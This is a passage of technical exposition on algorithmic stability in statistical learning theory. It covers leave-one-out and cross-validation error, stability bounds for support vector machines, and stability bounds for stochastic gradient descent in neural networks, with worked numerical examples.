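The proviso about training error is needed because Kearns and Ron construct an algorithm whose test error never changes and whose leave-one-out error always differs from it by 1/2. In a small version, the inputs are the digits 0 to 9 and the right answer is always 0. Predictor t answers 1 if the last digit of t + x is below 5, and 0 otherwise, so each of the ten predictors is wrong on exactly five inputs. The algorithm sets t to the last digit of the sum of the training inputs.

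Suppose the training inputs are 3, 4 and 9, which sum to 16. Without the 9, the sum t is 7. Testing that predictor on 9 gives 7 + 9 = 16, whose last digit is 6, so the answer is 0 and the test succeeds. Adding the removed point back always gives the original total, so every test has the same result. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0 or 1, while the test error is always 1/2.

Kearns and Ron's other negative result is that error stability is necessary for leave-one-out error to be a reliable estimate of test error. They state that if removing a point changes the test error by at least β₂ with probability at least β₁, then the leave-one-out error differs from the test error by at least τ with probability at least β₁β₂/2 − τ. Their proof has a gap because it relies on the average change in test error being at least β₁β₂/2, but increases and decreases can cancel.

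A simple algorithm is a counterexample to the theorem. The inputs are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the right answer is always 0. If the training set contains an even number of ones, the algorithm answers 0 everywhere and has a test error of 0. If the number is odd, it answers 1 on input 0 and 0 on input 1, and its test error is 1/2. Removing a one changes the test error by 1/2, so β₁ = β₂ = 1/2, and the theorem implies that the leave-one-out error differs from the test error by at least 0.06 on at least 6.5 per cent of training sets. But removing a zero doesn't change the predictor, and removing a one switches between two predictors that both answer 0 on input 1. Each removed point therefore gets the same answer as before, so the leave-one-out error is 0 when the number of ones is even and the sample's share of zeros when it is odd. With 1,000 points, it differs from the test error by at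 least 0.06 on fewer than 0.1 per cent of training sets.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* also notes that pathological algorithms can have poor error stability and still give perfectly accurate estimates. However, if the average test error differs between training on m − 1 and m points, leave-one-out error is biased by that difference. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) proves that a squared form of error stability is necessary for accurate estimates when the variance of the loss is low.

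### Stability as a condition for learning

Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2004) prove in *Statistical Learning* that an algorithm minimising training error over a class has CVloo stability if and only if its test error approaches the best in the class as the number of training points m grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution. CVloo stability requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing the training point zᵢ changes the loss at zᵢ by at most β, where β and δ go to zero as m grows, also at a rate that holds for every distribution. For bounded losses, this is equivalent to pointwise hypothesis stability.

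One direction follows from the identity. For such an algorithm, removing a point never lowers the loss at that point, so the average size of the change equals the average change. By the identity, this is the average test error at m − 1 points minus the average training error at m points. The best test error in the class always lies between these two averages, so if the change goes to zero, the average test error approaches the best. For the majority vote on 100 coin flips, the average training error is 0.46, and the best and average test errors are both 0.5.

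For other algorithms, CVloo stability is not enough. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which inputs vary continuously and the correct label is always +1. Their rule ignores the training labels. If m is even, it predicts +1 at its training points and −1 elsewhere, and if m is odd, it predicts −1 at its training points and +1 elsewhere. Removing a point changes the prediction everywhere except at that point, so the rule has perfect CVloo stability. For even m, its training error is 0 and its test error is 1.

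This example also refutes Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on the gap, which assumes only pointwise hypothesis stability β₂. With β₂ = 0, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1, but the gap is 1. Mukherjee and colleagues traced the mistake to a step in the proof that uses pointwise stability to compare two predictors at a point neither was trained on. The bound holds if hypothesis stability is also at most β₂.

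The other direction of the equivalence uses uniform convergence, which means that the training errors of all predictors in the class approach their test errors together. In classification and regression, a problem can be learned only if uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that with more general losses, some problems can be learned without it.

In their example, a predictor is a list of infinitely many numbers whose squares sum to at most 1. Each training example reveals a random half of the positions, and the loss is the Euclidean length of the revealed part. The best list is all zeros, with a loss of 0. However many examples arrive, some position stays hidden in all of them. A list with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere has a training error of 0 and a test error of 1/2, so minimising training error can fail. A small extra term in the loss makes it fail every time. Adding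 a penalty on the Euclidean length of the whole list restores stability, and if the penalty shrinks at the right rate as the number of examples grows, the test error approaches the lowest possible value.

Their general theorem concerns the existence of a stable rule. A problem is learnable if and only if some rule meets two conditions:

- For every training set, replacing one point changes the loss at any example by an amount that goes to zero, when averaged over which point is replaced. Uniform stability bounds the largest such change instead.
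- The rule's training error approaches the lowest possible in the class, for every distribution.

The first condition is easy to satisfy because of the averaging. Any rule that learns the problem can be made to satisfy it by running the rule on only √m of the m points. With 10,000 points, the rule uses 100, and replacing any of the other 9,900 has no effect. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average change in loss is at most 0.01. However, the predictor is only as accurate as one trained on 100 points. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the best rule for a problem to be stable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a rule that learns successfully but is not stable.

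### Confidence intervals from cross-validation

Leave-one-out error requires training m predictors, so practitioners more often use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k equal parts, often 5 or 10, and test a predictor on each part after training it on the others. Like leave-one-out error, the k-fold error equals, in expectation, the test error of a predictor trained on fewer points, in this case m(1 − 1/k).

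Lei gives conditions under which the usual margin of error for a cross-validation estimate is correct. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss across fresh examples, after averaging over training sets. If replacing one training point changes the loss at a fresh example by much less than σ/√m, in root mean square, the m losses behave almost like independent draws. The cross-validation error is then approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√m, and the spread of the m losses estimates σ. For 1,000 points and an error rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is 0.10 ± 0.019.

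The majority vote on coin flips fails the condition. In a tied sample all the losses are 1, so their spread is zero and the interval contains only the value 1. Even when the condition holds, the interval is for the average test error of the k predictors trained during cross-validation, not the predictor trained on all the data. An interval for the algorithm's average test error also needs a limit on the joint effect of replacing two points. Lei knows of no consistent estimate of that interval's width that uses only the original data.

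Choosing between two models is harder than estimating the test error of one. Lei reports that leave-one-out and k-fold cross-validation can fail to select the right model even in simple linear regression. With m training points, a correct model and one with a superfluous variable both have estimation errors of order 1/√m, and m held-out predictions can't reliably tell them apart, however large m is.

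Confidence intervals for the difference between two models have a related weakness. In a comparison, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two losses, which shrinks towards zero as two good models approach the same predictions. The effect of one training point must then be small relative to this shrinking σ. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows that the Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its weights, meets the requirement of a small effect relative to σ when evaluated alone. In comparisons, a small absolute effect is not enough, and the usual intervals can be invalid even with unlimited data.

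## How far one point can move a support vector machine

The bounds on the generalisation gap require a value for the uniform stability β. For support vector machines, Bousquet and Elisseeff calculate it from the regularisation strength λ, the number of training points m and the length of the longest input. Their Theorem 22 shows that raising λ directly limits how much one point can change the model, though it also worsens the fit to the training data.

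### The penalty limits the movement

Call the SVM's training objective J:

J(w) = (1/m) Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x) + λ‖w‖²

Let J₋ᵢ be the same objective without point i's term, and let w₋ᵢ minimise it. The factor 1/m stays as it was, so the balance between loss and penalty does not change. Suppose every input has length at most κ. (With a kernel k, κ² is the largest value of k(x, x), and the argument is the same.)

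The hinge loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards along any straight line through the space of weights. The penalty bends upwards everywhere. As a result, J rises by at least λ times the squared distance from its minimum, and so does J₋ᵢ. Write Δ for w₋ᵢ − w. The proof, slightly rearranged, has four steps:

1. Because w minimises J, J(w₋ᵢ) is at least J(w) + λ‖Δ‖².
2. Because w₋ᵢ minimises J₋ᵢ, J₋ᵢ(w) is at least J₋ᵢ(w₋ᵢ) + λ‖Δ‖².
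3. Add the two inequalities. J and J₋ᵢ differ only in point i's term, so everything else cancels. What remains is that 2λ‖Δ‖² is at most 1/m times the rise in the hinge loss at point i when w₋ᵢ replaces w.
4. The hinge loss changes no faster than the output, and the output at xᵢ changes by at most κ‖Δ‖. Therefore 2λ‖Δ‖² ≤ κ‖Δ‖/m.

Dividing by 2λ‖Δ‖ gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ κ/(2λm). The output at any input x then changes by at most κ²/(2λm), and since the hinge loss changes no more than the output, β has the same bound. This bound also holds for SVM regression, where the loss ignores errors below a threshold and grows linearly above it. The argument needs convexity, which a stack of SVMs lacks. It also needs a penalty that curves, unlike a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.

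With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and m = 1,000, removing one point moves the weights and any output by at most 0.05 each. For comparison, the weights have length at most 10, because J equals 1 at w = 0 and so λ‖w‖² can't exceed 1 at the minimum.

Some data sets reach this limit. Suppose every input is the number 1, and 500 labels are +1 and 500 are −1. Let p be the share of positive labels and q the share of negative labels. For λ = 0.01, the best w is 50(p − q), as long as that lies between −1 and 1. The shares are equal here, so w is 0. Removing one negative point raises w to 0.05, so the constant in the theorem can't be any smaller.

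Ordinary retraining averages the loss over the m − 1 remaining points, which has the same effect as removing the point's loss term and multiplying λ by (m − 1)/m. The change in λ moves w by at most about ‖w‖/m further, or 0.01 here. *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs* (2021) covers the general case where the data distribution, λ and the kernel all change slightly at once.

### What a smaller movement costs in fit

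Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 cuts the largest possible movement from 0.05 to 0.0005, but it also shrinks the predictor. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty, 2λw, cancels the average subgradient of the hinge losses, each of which has length at most κ. The weights therefore have length at most κ/(2λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1. No output is larger than 0.5 in size, so every training point has a hinge loss of at least 0.5. Because every loss is positive, the machine returns half the average of y times x over the training set, and points it misclassifies have no more influence than the others.

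For some data that rule gets the labels wrong as well. Suppose 800 of 1,000 points lie at (1, 0) with label +1 and the other 200 lie at (0.8, −0.6) with label −1. For λ = 0.01 the SVM returns w = (1, 3), whose outputs of +1 and −1 match the labels exactly. For λ = 1 it returns w = (0.32, 0.06), whose output at the smaller cluster is +0.22, so it mislabels all 200 points there. The SVM labels the smaller cluster correctly only if λ is below 0.045, where the theorem's limit on the movement is at least 0.011.

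Deleting a point does not necessarily move the weights far when λ is small. For λ = 0.01, deleting any one of these 1,000 points leaves w = (1, 3) unchanged, because the other copies of the point keep the boundary where it is. For λ = 1, deleting a point moves the weights by 0.0005, the most the theorem allows. β measures the worst case over training sets, and the two-cluster set is far from the worst case for λ = 0.01.

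### From outputs to labels

An SVM's output changes smoothly, but its label is the sign of that output and can jump. In the example with 500 labels of each kind, removing a positive point moves w from 0 to −0.05, and removing a negative one moves it to 0.05. The outputs of the two resulting SVMs differ by only 0.1, but the SVMs give every input opposite labels. So with the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong labels, β is 1 no matter how large λ is.

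The margin loss, Bousquet and Elisseeff's linear slope of width γ, removes the jump and brings β down to β/γ. It is 1 if y f(x) is zero or less, 0 if y f(x) is at least γ, and 1 − y f(x)/γ in between. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its average over fresh examples is a bound on the error rate. Putting β/γ into Theorem 12, their general bound on the gap, gives Theorem 17. With probability at least 1 − δ,

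error rate ≤ average margin loss on the training set + 2β/γ + (4mβ/γ + 1) √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

The user must fix γ before seeing the data. Another theorem covers all values of γ up to a fixed maximum at once, but it multiplies β by e ≈ 2.72 and adds a very slowly growing term.

The table applies Theorem 17 to the two-cluster data with γ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| λ | Largest movement of an output | Training points with the wrong label | Average margin loss | Bound on the gap | Bound on the error rate |
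|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0% | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

No row guarantees an error rate below 0.5, which is the error rate of a coin flip. At λ = 0.01 the machine fits the training points perfectly, but the bound on the gap is too large to be useful. At λ = 1 the bound on the gap is reasonably small, but the margin loss is large. More data resolves this conflict. With a million points in the same proportions and λ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is 0.25.

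If λ stays fixed, β falls like 1/m, as Theorem 12 requires. Practitioners usually lower λ as the training set grows, so the machine can fit finer detail. If λ falls like 1/√m, so does β, which is too slow for the bound from Theorem 17 to keep tightening.

### The bias term

Most SVMs in use compute f(x) = w·x + b, where the bias b lets the boundary lie away from the origin, and their penalty does not include b. Bousquet and Elisseeff leave b out of their proof and call including it an open question. Including b causes difficulty in the first two steps of the proof, because an objective that does not penalise b may not curve in the direction of b.

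The theorem can't extend to a free b. Suppose 1,001 points all have the same input, with 501 labeled +1 and 500 labeled −1. The machine can reach any output with b alone, so w is 0, and the hinge loss is smallest at b = 1. If the counts are swapped, the best b is −1. Removing one point from the majority leaves 500 of each label in both cases, and every b between −1 and 1 is then equally good. Whichever value the algorithm picks is at least 1 away from +1 or from −1, so removing one point moves the output by at least 1 on one of the two original sets. The same is true with more points split this way or with a larger λ.

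The negative answer concerns uniform stability, not the error of these machines. Hush, Scovel and Steinwart (2007), in *Stability of Unstable Learning Algorithms*, used a partial form of stability to bound the deviation of the error for SVMs with a variable b. Penalising b along with w also makes the machine uniformly stable. This is equivalent to adding a constant feature of 1 to every input, which raises κ² by 1, so for κ = 1 the limit on an output's movement doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Leaving b out seems to reduce accuracy little with flexible kernels. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, reached accuracy comparable to that of SVMs with b.

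### Points that do not matter

Theorem 22 treats every point as if it were the most influential one. The solution of the optimisation problem gives each point's influence separately. It has the form

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C = 1/(2λm). A point beyond the margin, with y f(x) greater than 1, has αᵢ = 0. A point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary has αᵢ = C, and one exactly on the margin can have any value between. The support vectors are the points with αᵢ above zero. Keeping track of αᵢ in the proof of Theorem 22 shows that removing point i moves the weights by at most αᵢ times the length of xᵢ. The theorem's κ/(2λm) is the case αᵢ = C. For a point that is not a support vector the movement is exactly zero.

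Removing a point that is not a support vector leaves the machine unchanged, and the machine classifies that point correctly, so the point adds nothing to the leave-one-out error. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most the number of support vectors divided by m, the number of training points, and a single training run is enough to compute this bound. An SVM with 1,000 training points and 80 support vectors has a leave-one-out error of at most 8 per cent.

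The margin gives another bound if the data are separable. The hard-margin SVM uses the shortest w for which y f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point, and its margin, ρ, is 1/‖w‖. By the bound on how far the weights move, removing point i lowers y f(x) at that point by at most αᵢκ². The retrained SVM misclassifies the point only if y f(x) falls from at least 1 to 0 or less, which requires αᵢ ≥ 1/κ². Every support vector has y f(x) = 1, so the αᵢ add up to ‖w‖², or 1/ρ². At most κ²/ρ² of them can be as large as 1/κ², so there are at most κ²/ρ² leave-one-out errors.

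With a free bias, the squared diameter D² of a ball containing the inputs replaces κ². MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* combines the two bounds to show that the leave-one-out error on m + 1 points is at most min(s, D²/ρ²)/(m + 1), where s is the number of support vectors. By the leave-one-out identity, the average of this bound is also an upper bound on the average test error of a machine trained on m points. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it holds even for kernels with infinitely many features.

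On the two-cluster data with λ = 0.01, the SVM is the same as the hard-margin SVM, and all 1,000 points lie on the margin. If copies of a point share its influence equally, all 1,000 points are support vectors, so counting support vectors shows only that the leave-one-out error is at most 1. The margin is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the margin bound allows at most 10 errors, or 1 per cent. The true leave-one-out error is 0.

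### The span of a support vector

Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, close this gap by accounting for how well the remaining support vectors can replace the one removed. When support vector p leaves the training set, the others must take over its influence αₚ. The span Sₚ is the distance from xₚ to the nearest allowed weighted combination of the other support vectors on the margin. A combination is allowed if its weights, which may be negative, add up to 1 and keep every α between 0 and C once the others have taken over.

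If the same points remain support vectors after the removal, then y f(x) at xₚ falls by exactly αₚSₚ². The removed point becomes an error if this drop is at least the original y f(x). Counting such points and dividing by m gives the span rule, an estimate of the leave-one-out error that requires only one training run. In the two-cluster data, every point has copies at distance zero, so Sₚ = 0 and the rule gives the correct leave-one-out error of 0. In general, Sₚ is at most the diameter of the ball around the support vectors, and it can be much smaller.

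Removing a point usually does change the set of support vectors somewhat, but Chapelle and Vapnik argue that few points violate the assumption that it stays the same. They tested the span rule in two experiments. In the first, they split 7,291 images of handwritten digits into 23 training sets of 317, trained SVMs to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and measured the test error on 2,007 other images. They varied the width of the kernel, which sets how far each training point's influence reaches. In the second, they made 100 random splits of a noisy breast-cancer data set into 200 training and 77 test examples and varied C. In both experiments, the span rule's error estimate was lowest at the settings where the test error was lowest, and the two curves were almost identical. Computing the spans took about as long as training the SVM once, whereas actually leaving out each of 317 points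 in turn requires 317 training runs.

They also tried the plain ratio of squared radius to squared margin on the digits. It was lowest at the right kernel width, but its values ran into the thousands for training sets of 317 points, and its curve had a different shape from the test error's. When the kernel is wide, the inputs lie in a very flat ellipsoid, so a sphere around them greatly overstates their spread. Stretching the data to fill a box before computing the ratio brought the values down to about 100 or less and gave the curve the right shape.

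For regression, the difference between the two kinds of bound matters more. In *Leave-one-out Bounds for Support Vector Regression Model Selection*, Chang and Lin derived a radius-margin bound and a span bound for SVMs that predict quantities, and chose each SVM's three settings by minimising one or the other. They used eight data sets of 74 to 1,000 examples and trained on four fifths of each in 30 random splits. For five of the data sets, the table gives the mean squared error on the held-out fifth, next to the result of an exhaustive search by five-fold cross-validation.

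| Data set | Radius-margin bound | Span bound | Five-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 8.16 | 7.05 | 7.12 |
| housing | 23.1 | 9.19 | 9.32 |
| add10 | 6.49 | 1.95 | 1.82 |
| cpusmall | 34.0 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| abalone | 10.7 | 5.07 | 5.09 |

Chang and Lin had to smooth the span before using it in a gradient-based search, because the span jumps as the settings vary and the search needs a continuous function. Settings chosen by the span bound did about as well as those from cross-validation. On the housing data, the search took 159 seconds with the span bound and 2,369 seconds with cross-validation, which had to try 2,312 combinations of settings. The radius-margin bound was the fastest method but by far the least accurate.

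A later test gave similar results for classifiers in which some training examples count more than others. Sarafis, Diou and Delopoulos (2018), in *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection*, used 14 benchmark data sets to compare the span rule with cross-validation and with a leave-one-out bound that is faster to compute. The span rule had the smallest mean squared difference from the actual test error. These experiments show that the rule is a good guide for choosing settings, but they don't guarantee its accuracy, because it is exact only under an assumption that most data sets violate.

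### Noisy labels

If the labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor makes errors, and several of these bounds fail no matter how much data there is. Steinwart showed this in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?* by finding the limits of an SVM's outputs as m grows and λ shrinks slowly to zero, with a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. With the hinge loss, the outputs at nearly all training points approach +1 or −1, whichever label is more likely at that point. With the squared hinge loss, a common variant, they approach the probability of a positive label minus the probability of a negative one.

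The second limit weakens bounds that count the training points whose margin y f(x) is below some γ. Suppose the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label matches it 70 per cent of the time. The squared-hinge machine learns the right rule, with a test error of 0.3, the lowest possible, and its outputs have size about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With γ = 0.5, every training point has a margin below γ, so the bound on the test error is above 1 for any λ and any amount of data. A smaller γ would avoid the problem here. But when the noise varies across inputs, then for any fixed γ there are usually some inputs close to the boundary whose outputs have size below γ.

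Bounds that count support vectors have a similar weakness, which also affects the ordinary hinge loss. Every training point that the SVM misclassifies is a support vector, so on large samples the share of support vectors is at least the lowest achievable error. Often it is about twice as large. Suppose 1,000 points all have the input 1, with 900 positive labels and 100 negative ones, and λ = 0.01. The SVM returns w = 1 and makes 100 errors, the fewest possible. All 100 negative points are support vectors, and at least 120 positive points must also be support vectors to balance them and the penalty. The count therefore gives an upper bound of at least 22 per cent on the leave-one-out error, which is actually 10 per cent. Steinwart calculates that, on noisy problems with large samples, one of the sharpest bounds based on support vectors is typically at least 1.5 times the lowest achievable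 error for the hinge loss and at least twice that error for the squared hinge.

Steinwart exempts margin-based bounds for the hinge loss from most of this criticism, and cites Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability results as the most recent of the good ones. In the example with 900 positive labels, the outputs are exactly 1, so with γ = 1 the margin loss is 0 on the 900 positive points and 1 on the other 100. Its average is 0.10, the true error rate. Theorem 17 is uninformative on this data set because its bound on the gap is still 7.9 at 1,000 points. That bound goes to zero only if λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√m.

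### The best possible bound for separable data

On data without noise, the fact that most points don't matter leads to a far stronger guarantee than Theorem 17. In a space with n features, some set of at most n + 1 training points determines the hard-margin SVM completely, and removing any other point leaves that set unchanged. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used this in 1974 to show that the average test error is at most (n + 1)/(m + 1). Whether a similarly sharp bound holds with high probability for a single training set stayed open until Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved one. Write ℓ for n + 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is below

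(2/(m − 2ℓ)) × (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

The formula follows from a short argument about held-out data:

- Cut the training set into 2ℓ equal blocks. The ℓ points that determine the machine lie in at most ℓ blocks, so at least ℓ blocks, about half of the data, contain none of them.
- Training on the other half alone would give the same machine. The untouched half is therefore a fair test set for it, and the machine makes no errors there.
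- A machine with test error ε passes m/2 fair tests with probability at most e^(−εm/2). There are fewer than 4^ℓ ways to choose which ℓ blocks serve as the test set, and allowing for all of them gives the term ℓ ln 4.

For the two-cluster data, with two features, 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, the new bound is 0.014, while Theorem 17 gives 7.9 for the same SVM. With ten features, the new bound is 0.037, and the bound on the average is 0.011. Up to a constant factor, no learning algorithm can have a better guarantee for straight-line boundaries. Earlier bounds for the SVM had either an extra factor of ln(1/ε) or the product of n and ln(1/δ) instead of their sum.

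The theorem requires a boundary that separates the classes perfectly, and it becomes useless when a kernel creates more features than there are training points. Bounds based on the margin can be used in that case. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) applies the same technique to prove a margin bound for separable data that is a logarithmic factor smaller than earlier bounds and provably optimal, and extends the method to classifiers that make some training errors. For data on which only a fraction of the points have a given margin, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves the first bound with the best possible trade-off, for large samples, between the margin, that fraction, m and δ. Steinwart's example still applies to this bound, because a squared-hinge machine trained on noisy labels can give nearly every training point a margin below the chosen one.

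## What can be proved for networks trained by gradient descent

The stability proof for support vector machines relies on the training objective being at least λ‖Δ‖² higher at distance ‖Δ‖ from the minimum than at the minimum itself. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, prove stability for a wider family of convex problems from the same kind of property. The objective of a layered network doesn't have this property. Take the two-layer model f(x) = v·u·x with one training point (1, 6) and λ = 0.1, so that training minimises (uv − 6)² + 0.1(u² + v²). This objective is lowest at both u = v = 2.43 and u = v = −2.43. The squared distance between these minima is 47, so the first step of the SVM proof would require the objective to be at least 4.7 higher at one than at the other, but it is equal at both.

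These two minima compute the same function. In a larger network, different minima can give different predictions, and removing one training point can change which is lowest. Practitioners also often stop training before it reaches a minimum, so a proof about minima does not cover the weights they end up with. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, therefore analysed the training steps themselves.

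### Two runs with the same random choices

At each step, SGD picks a training example at random, computes the gradient of its loss, and subtracts η times that gradient from the weights, where η is the step size. Suppose we run SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of picks. The distance between the two weight vectors starts at zero, and the proof bounds how fast it can grow.

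Two assumptions limit the growth. The gradient of the loss on any example has length at most L, so a distance d between the final weights changes the loss on any example by at most Ld. The loss is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most B times the distance between two weight vectors. Each step is then one of two kinds:

- With probability 1 − 1/m, SGD picks an example that both sets share. If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/B, this step cannot push the runs apart. In one dimension, a curvature c between 0 and B multiplies the distance by |1 − ηc|, which is at most 1.
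- With probability 1/m, SGD picks the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

On average the distance grows by at most 2ηL/m per step. Adding up the T steps and multiplying by L gives

s ≤ (2L²/m) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

where s is again the largest change in loss from replacing one training point, now averaged over SGD's random picks. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, and SGD may use each example many times.

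If the loss on every example also curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, each step on a shared example brings the two runs closer together. This offsets the occasional push apart caused by the example that differs, and s stays below 2L²/(γm) however long training runs. A penalty λ‖w‖² gives γ = 2λ, so the bound becomes L²/(λm). When L equals the input length κ, this is twice Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for removing a point from an SVM. The factor of two is expected because replacing a point means removing one and adding another.

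### Without convexity

A network's curvature can be negative, and a shared step can then multiply the distance by as much as 1 + ηB. With B = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, this factor compounds over 10,000 steps to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why this leads to very small steps. The product of the factors is about exp(B × the sum of the step sizes), so it grows only polynomially with T if the sum grows like ln T, which requires step sizes of order 1/t at step t.

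Small steps alone do not guarantee a useful bound. With η = 1/t, L = B = 1 and m = 1,000, the recursion bounds s after 10,000 steps by about 20, although the loss lies between 0 and 1. Hardt and colleagues reduce the bound by using a "burn-in" period. The two runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example. SGD draws it in the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/m, and in that case the proof assumes the largest possible change in loss, 1. Otherwise the runs start to separate only after step t₀, when the steps are already small and fewer remain to amplify the difference.

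In the example, the best choice of t₀ is 141. The chance of an early draw is at most 14 per cent, which adds 0.14 to the bound. Any later difference grows at most 71-fold by step 10,000, which adds another 0.14, so the bound is 0.28 instead of 20.

In general, suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, its gradients have length at most L, it is B-smooth, and the step sizes never increase and are at most c/t. Then

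s ≤ (1 + 1/(Bc))/(m − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(Bc+1)) × T^(Bc/(Bc+1))

The table shows how the bounds grow with training time for m = 1,000 and L = B = c = 1.

| Passes over the data | Steps T | Convex, η = 0.01 | Convex, η = 1/t | Non-convex, η = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.024 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.029 | 2.8 |

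The non-convex column depends heavily on B. With B = 10, the bound is 0.63 after one pass and 5.1 after ten. Shrinking c by a factor of ten restores the slow growth, but the steps may then be too small to train the network. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, point out that with such small steps, training may need exponentially many iterations to get near a point where the gradient vanishes.

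Several common training techniques improve these bounds. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, replaces B with B minus the decay rate. In the example, a decay rate of 0.5 lowers the non-convex bound after 100 passes from 0.90 to 0.22. Dropout, which ignores a random part of each gradient, lowers L, and so does clipping long gradients. Without such techniques, there is little room to improve bounds that don't depend on the data. For these, *Stability of SGD* (2021) proves lower bounds that essentially match the upper bounds for convex, strongly convex and non-convex losses.

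### Full gradient descent can be unstable

Full gradient descent uses the average gradient over all training points at every step. The differing example therefore influences the first step, so there is no burn-in period, as there is in SGD before that example is first sampled. Hardt and colleagues sketched a case in which this should make full gradient descent less stable than SGD, and Charles and Papailiopoulos worked out such a case.

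Their model has a single weight w and predicts w²x² + wx, with squared loss. Apart from one last example, the training set is half copies of (−1, 1) and half copies of (−1/2, 1). The average loss on these copies has two minima, at about w = −0.70 and w = 1.69, and a local maximum between them at w = 0.598. If training starts at this maximum, the gradients of the two groups are −0.486 and +0.486, so they cancel and the last example alone determines the direction of the first step.

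The last example has y = 0 and x close to −0.836. Its loss has a peak near the ridge, and a tiny change in x moves this peak from one side of the ridge to the other. Gradient descent started on the ridge therefore goes left with one version of the example and right with the other. The two runs end in different valleys, and their losses on the example (−1/2, 1) differ by about 1. More data doesn't prevent this, because the other gradients still cancel.

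From the same start, SGD with a step size of 1 behaves differently. The first point it picks almost always comes from one of the two groups, and a gradient of 0.486 is enough to move the weight off the ridge. With probability 1 − 1/m, the runs on the two training sets make the same first pick, move in the same direction and end up within about 1/m of each other, so the average change in loss is of order 1/m. SGD's result is still unpredictable, because the first pick determines which valley it ends in. Stability does not measure this variation, since it compares the two training sets after averaging over the picks.

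In this example, the two runs of gradient descent separate only if the starting weight lies in an interval whose width shrinks like 1/m. If the starting weight is random and spread over a wide range, and the steps are small, the chance of landing there is of order 1/m, so gradient descent is stable on this problem in the same averaged sense as SGD. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove only that gradient descent from a fixed start has no uniform stability guarantee without convexity.

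### The same bound for true and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the architecture and optimiser settings the same. An Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100 per cent training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent with the true labels and 9.78 per cent with the random ones, about what guessing achieves.

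Because s is a maximum over all training sets, whatever their labels, it is the same for both runs. The average gap is at most s for any source of data, and with random labels the gap was 0.90. So s is at least about 0.9 for this training procedure, and no bound that contains s can explain the gap of 0.14 with true labels.

This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues' theorem. A run short enough for their bound to be small could not have fitted random labels, because its training error would have to be close to its test error. But Zhang and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. A limit on training time that rules out memorising random labels can therefore be at most a small multiple of the time needed to fit the true labels completely. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random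 labels perfectly, but AlexNet, an older image network, did not.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that progress needs a weaker notion of stability. Hardt and Recht agree that uniform stability cannot explain why large networks generalise, but they hope a notion that depends on the data can. One reason is that when two real networks are trained on datasets that differ in one point, their weights separate more slowly than the theory allows.

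### Bounds that depend on the data

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst-case constants with properties of the specific problem. Their bound on the generalization gap depends on the test error at the starting weights for convex losses, and on the average curvature around those weights for non-convex losses. They suggest comparing several starting points and training from the most favourable one. Their non-convex analysis still needs step sizes of order 1/t.

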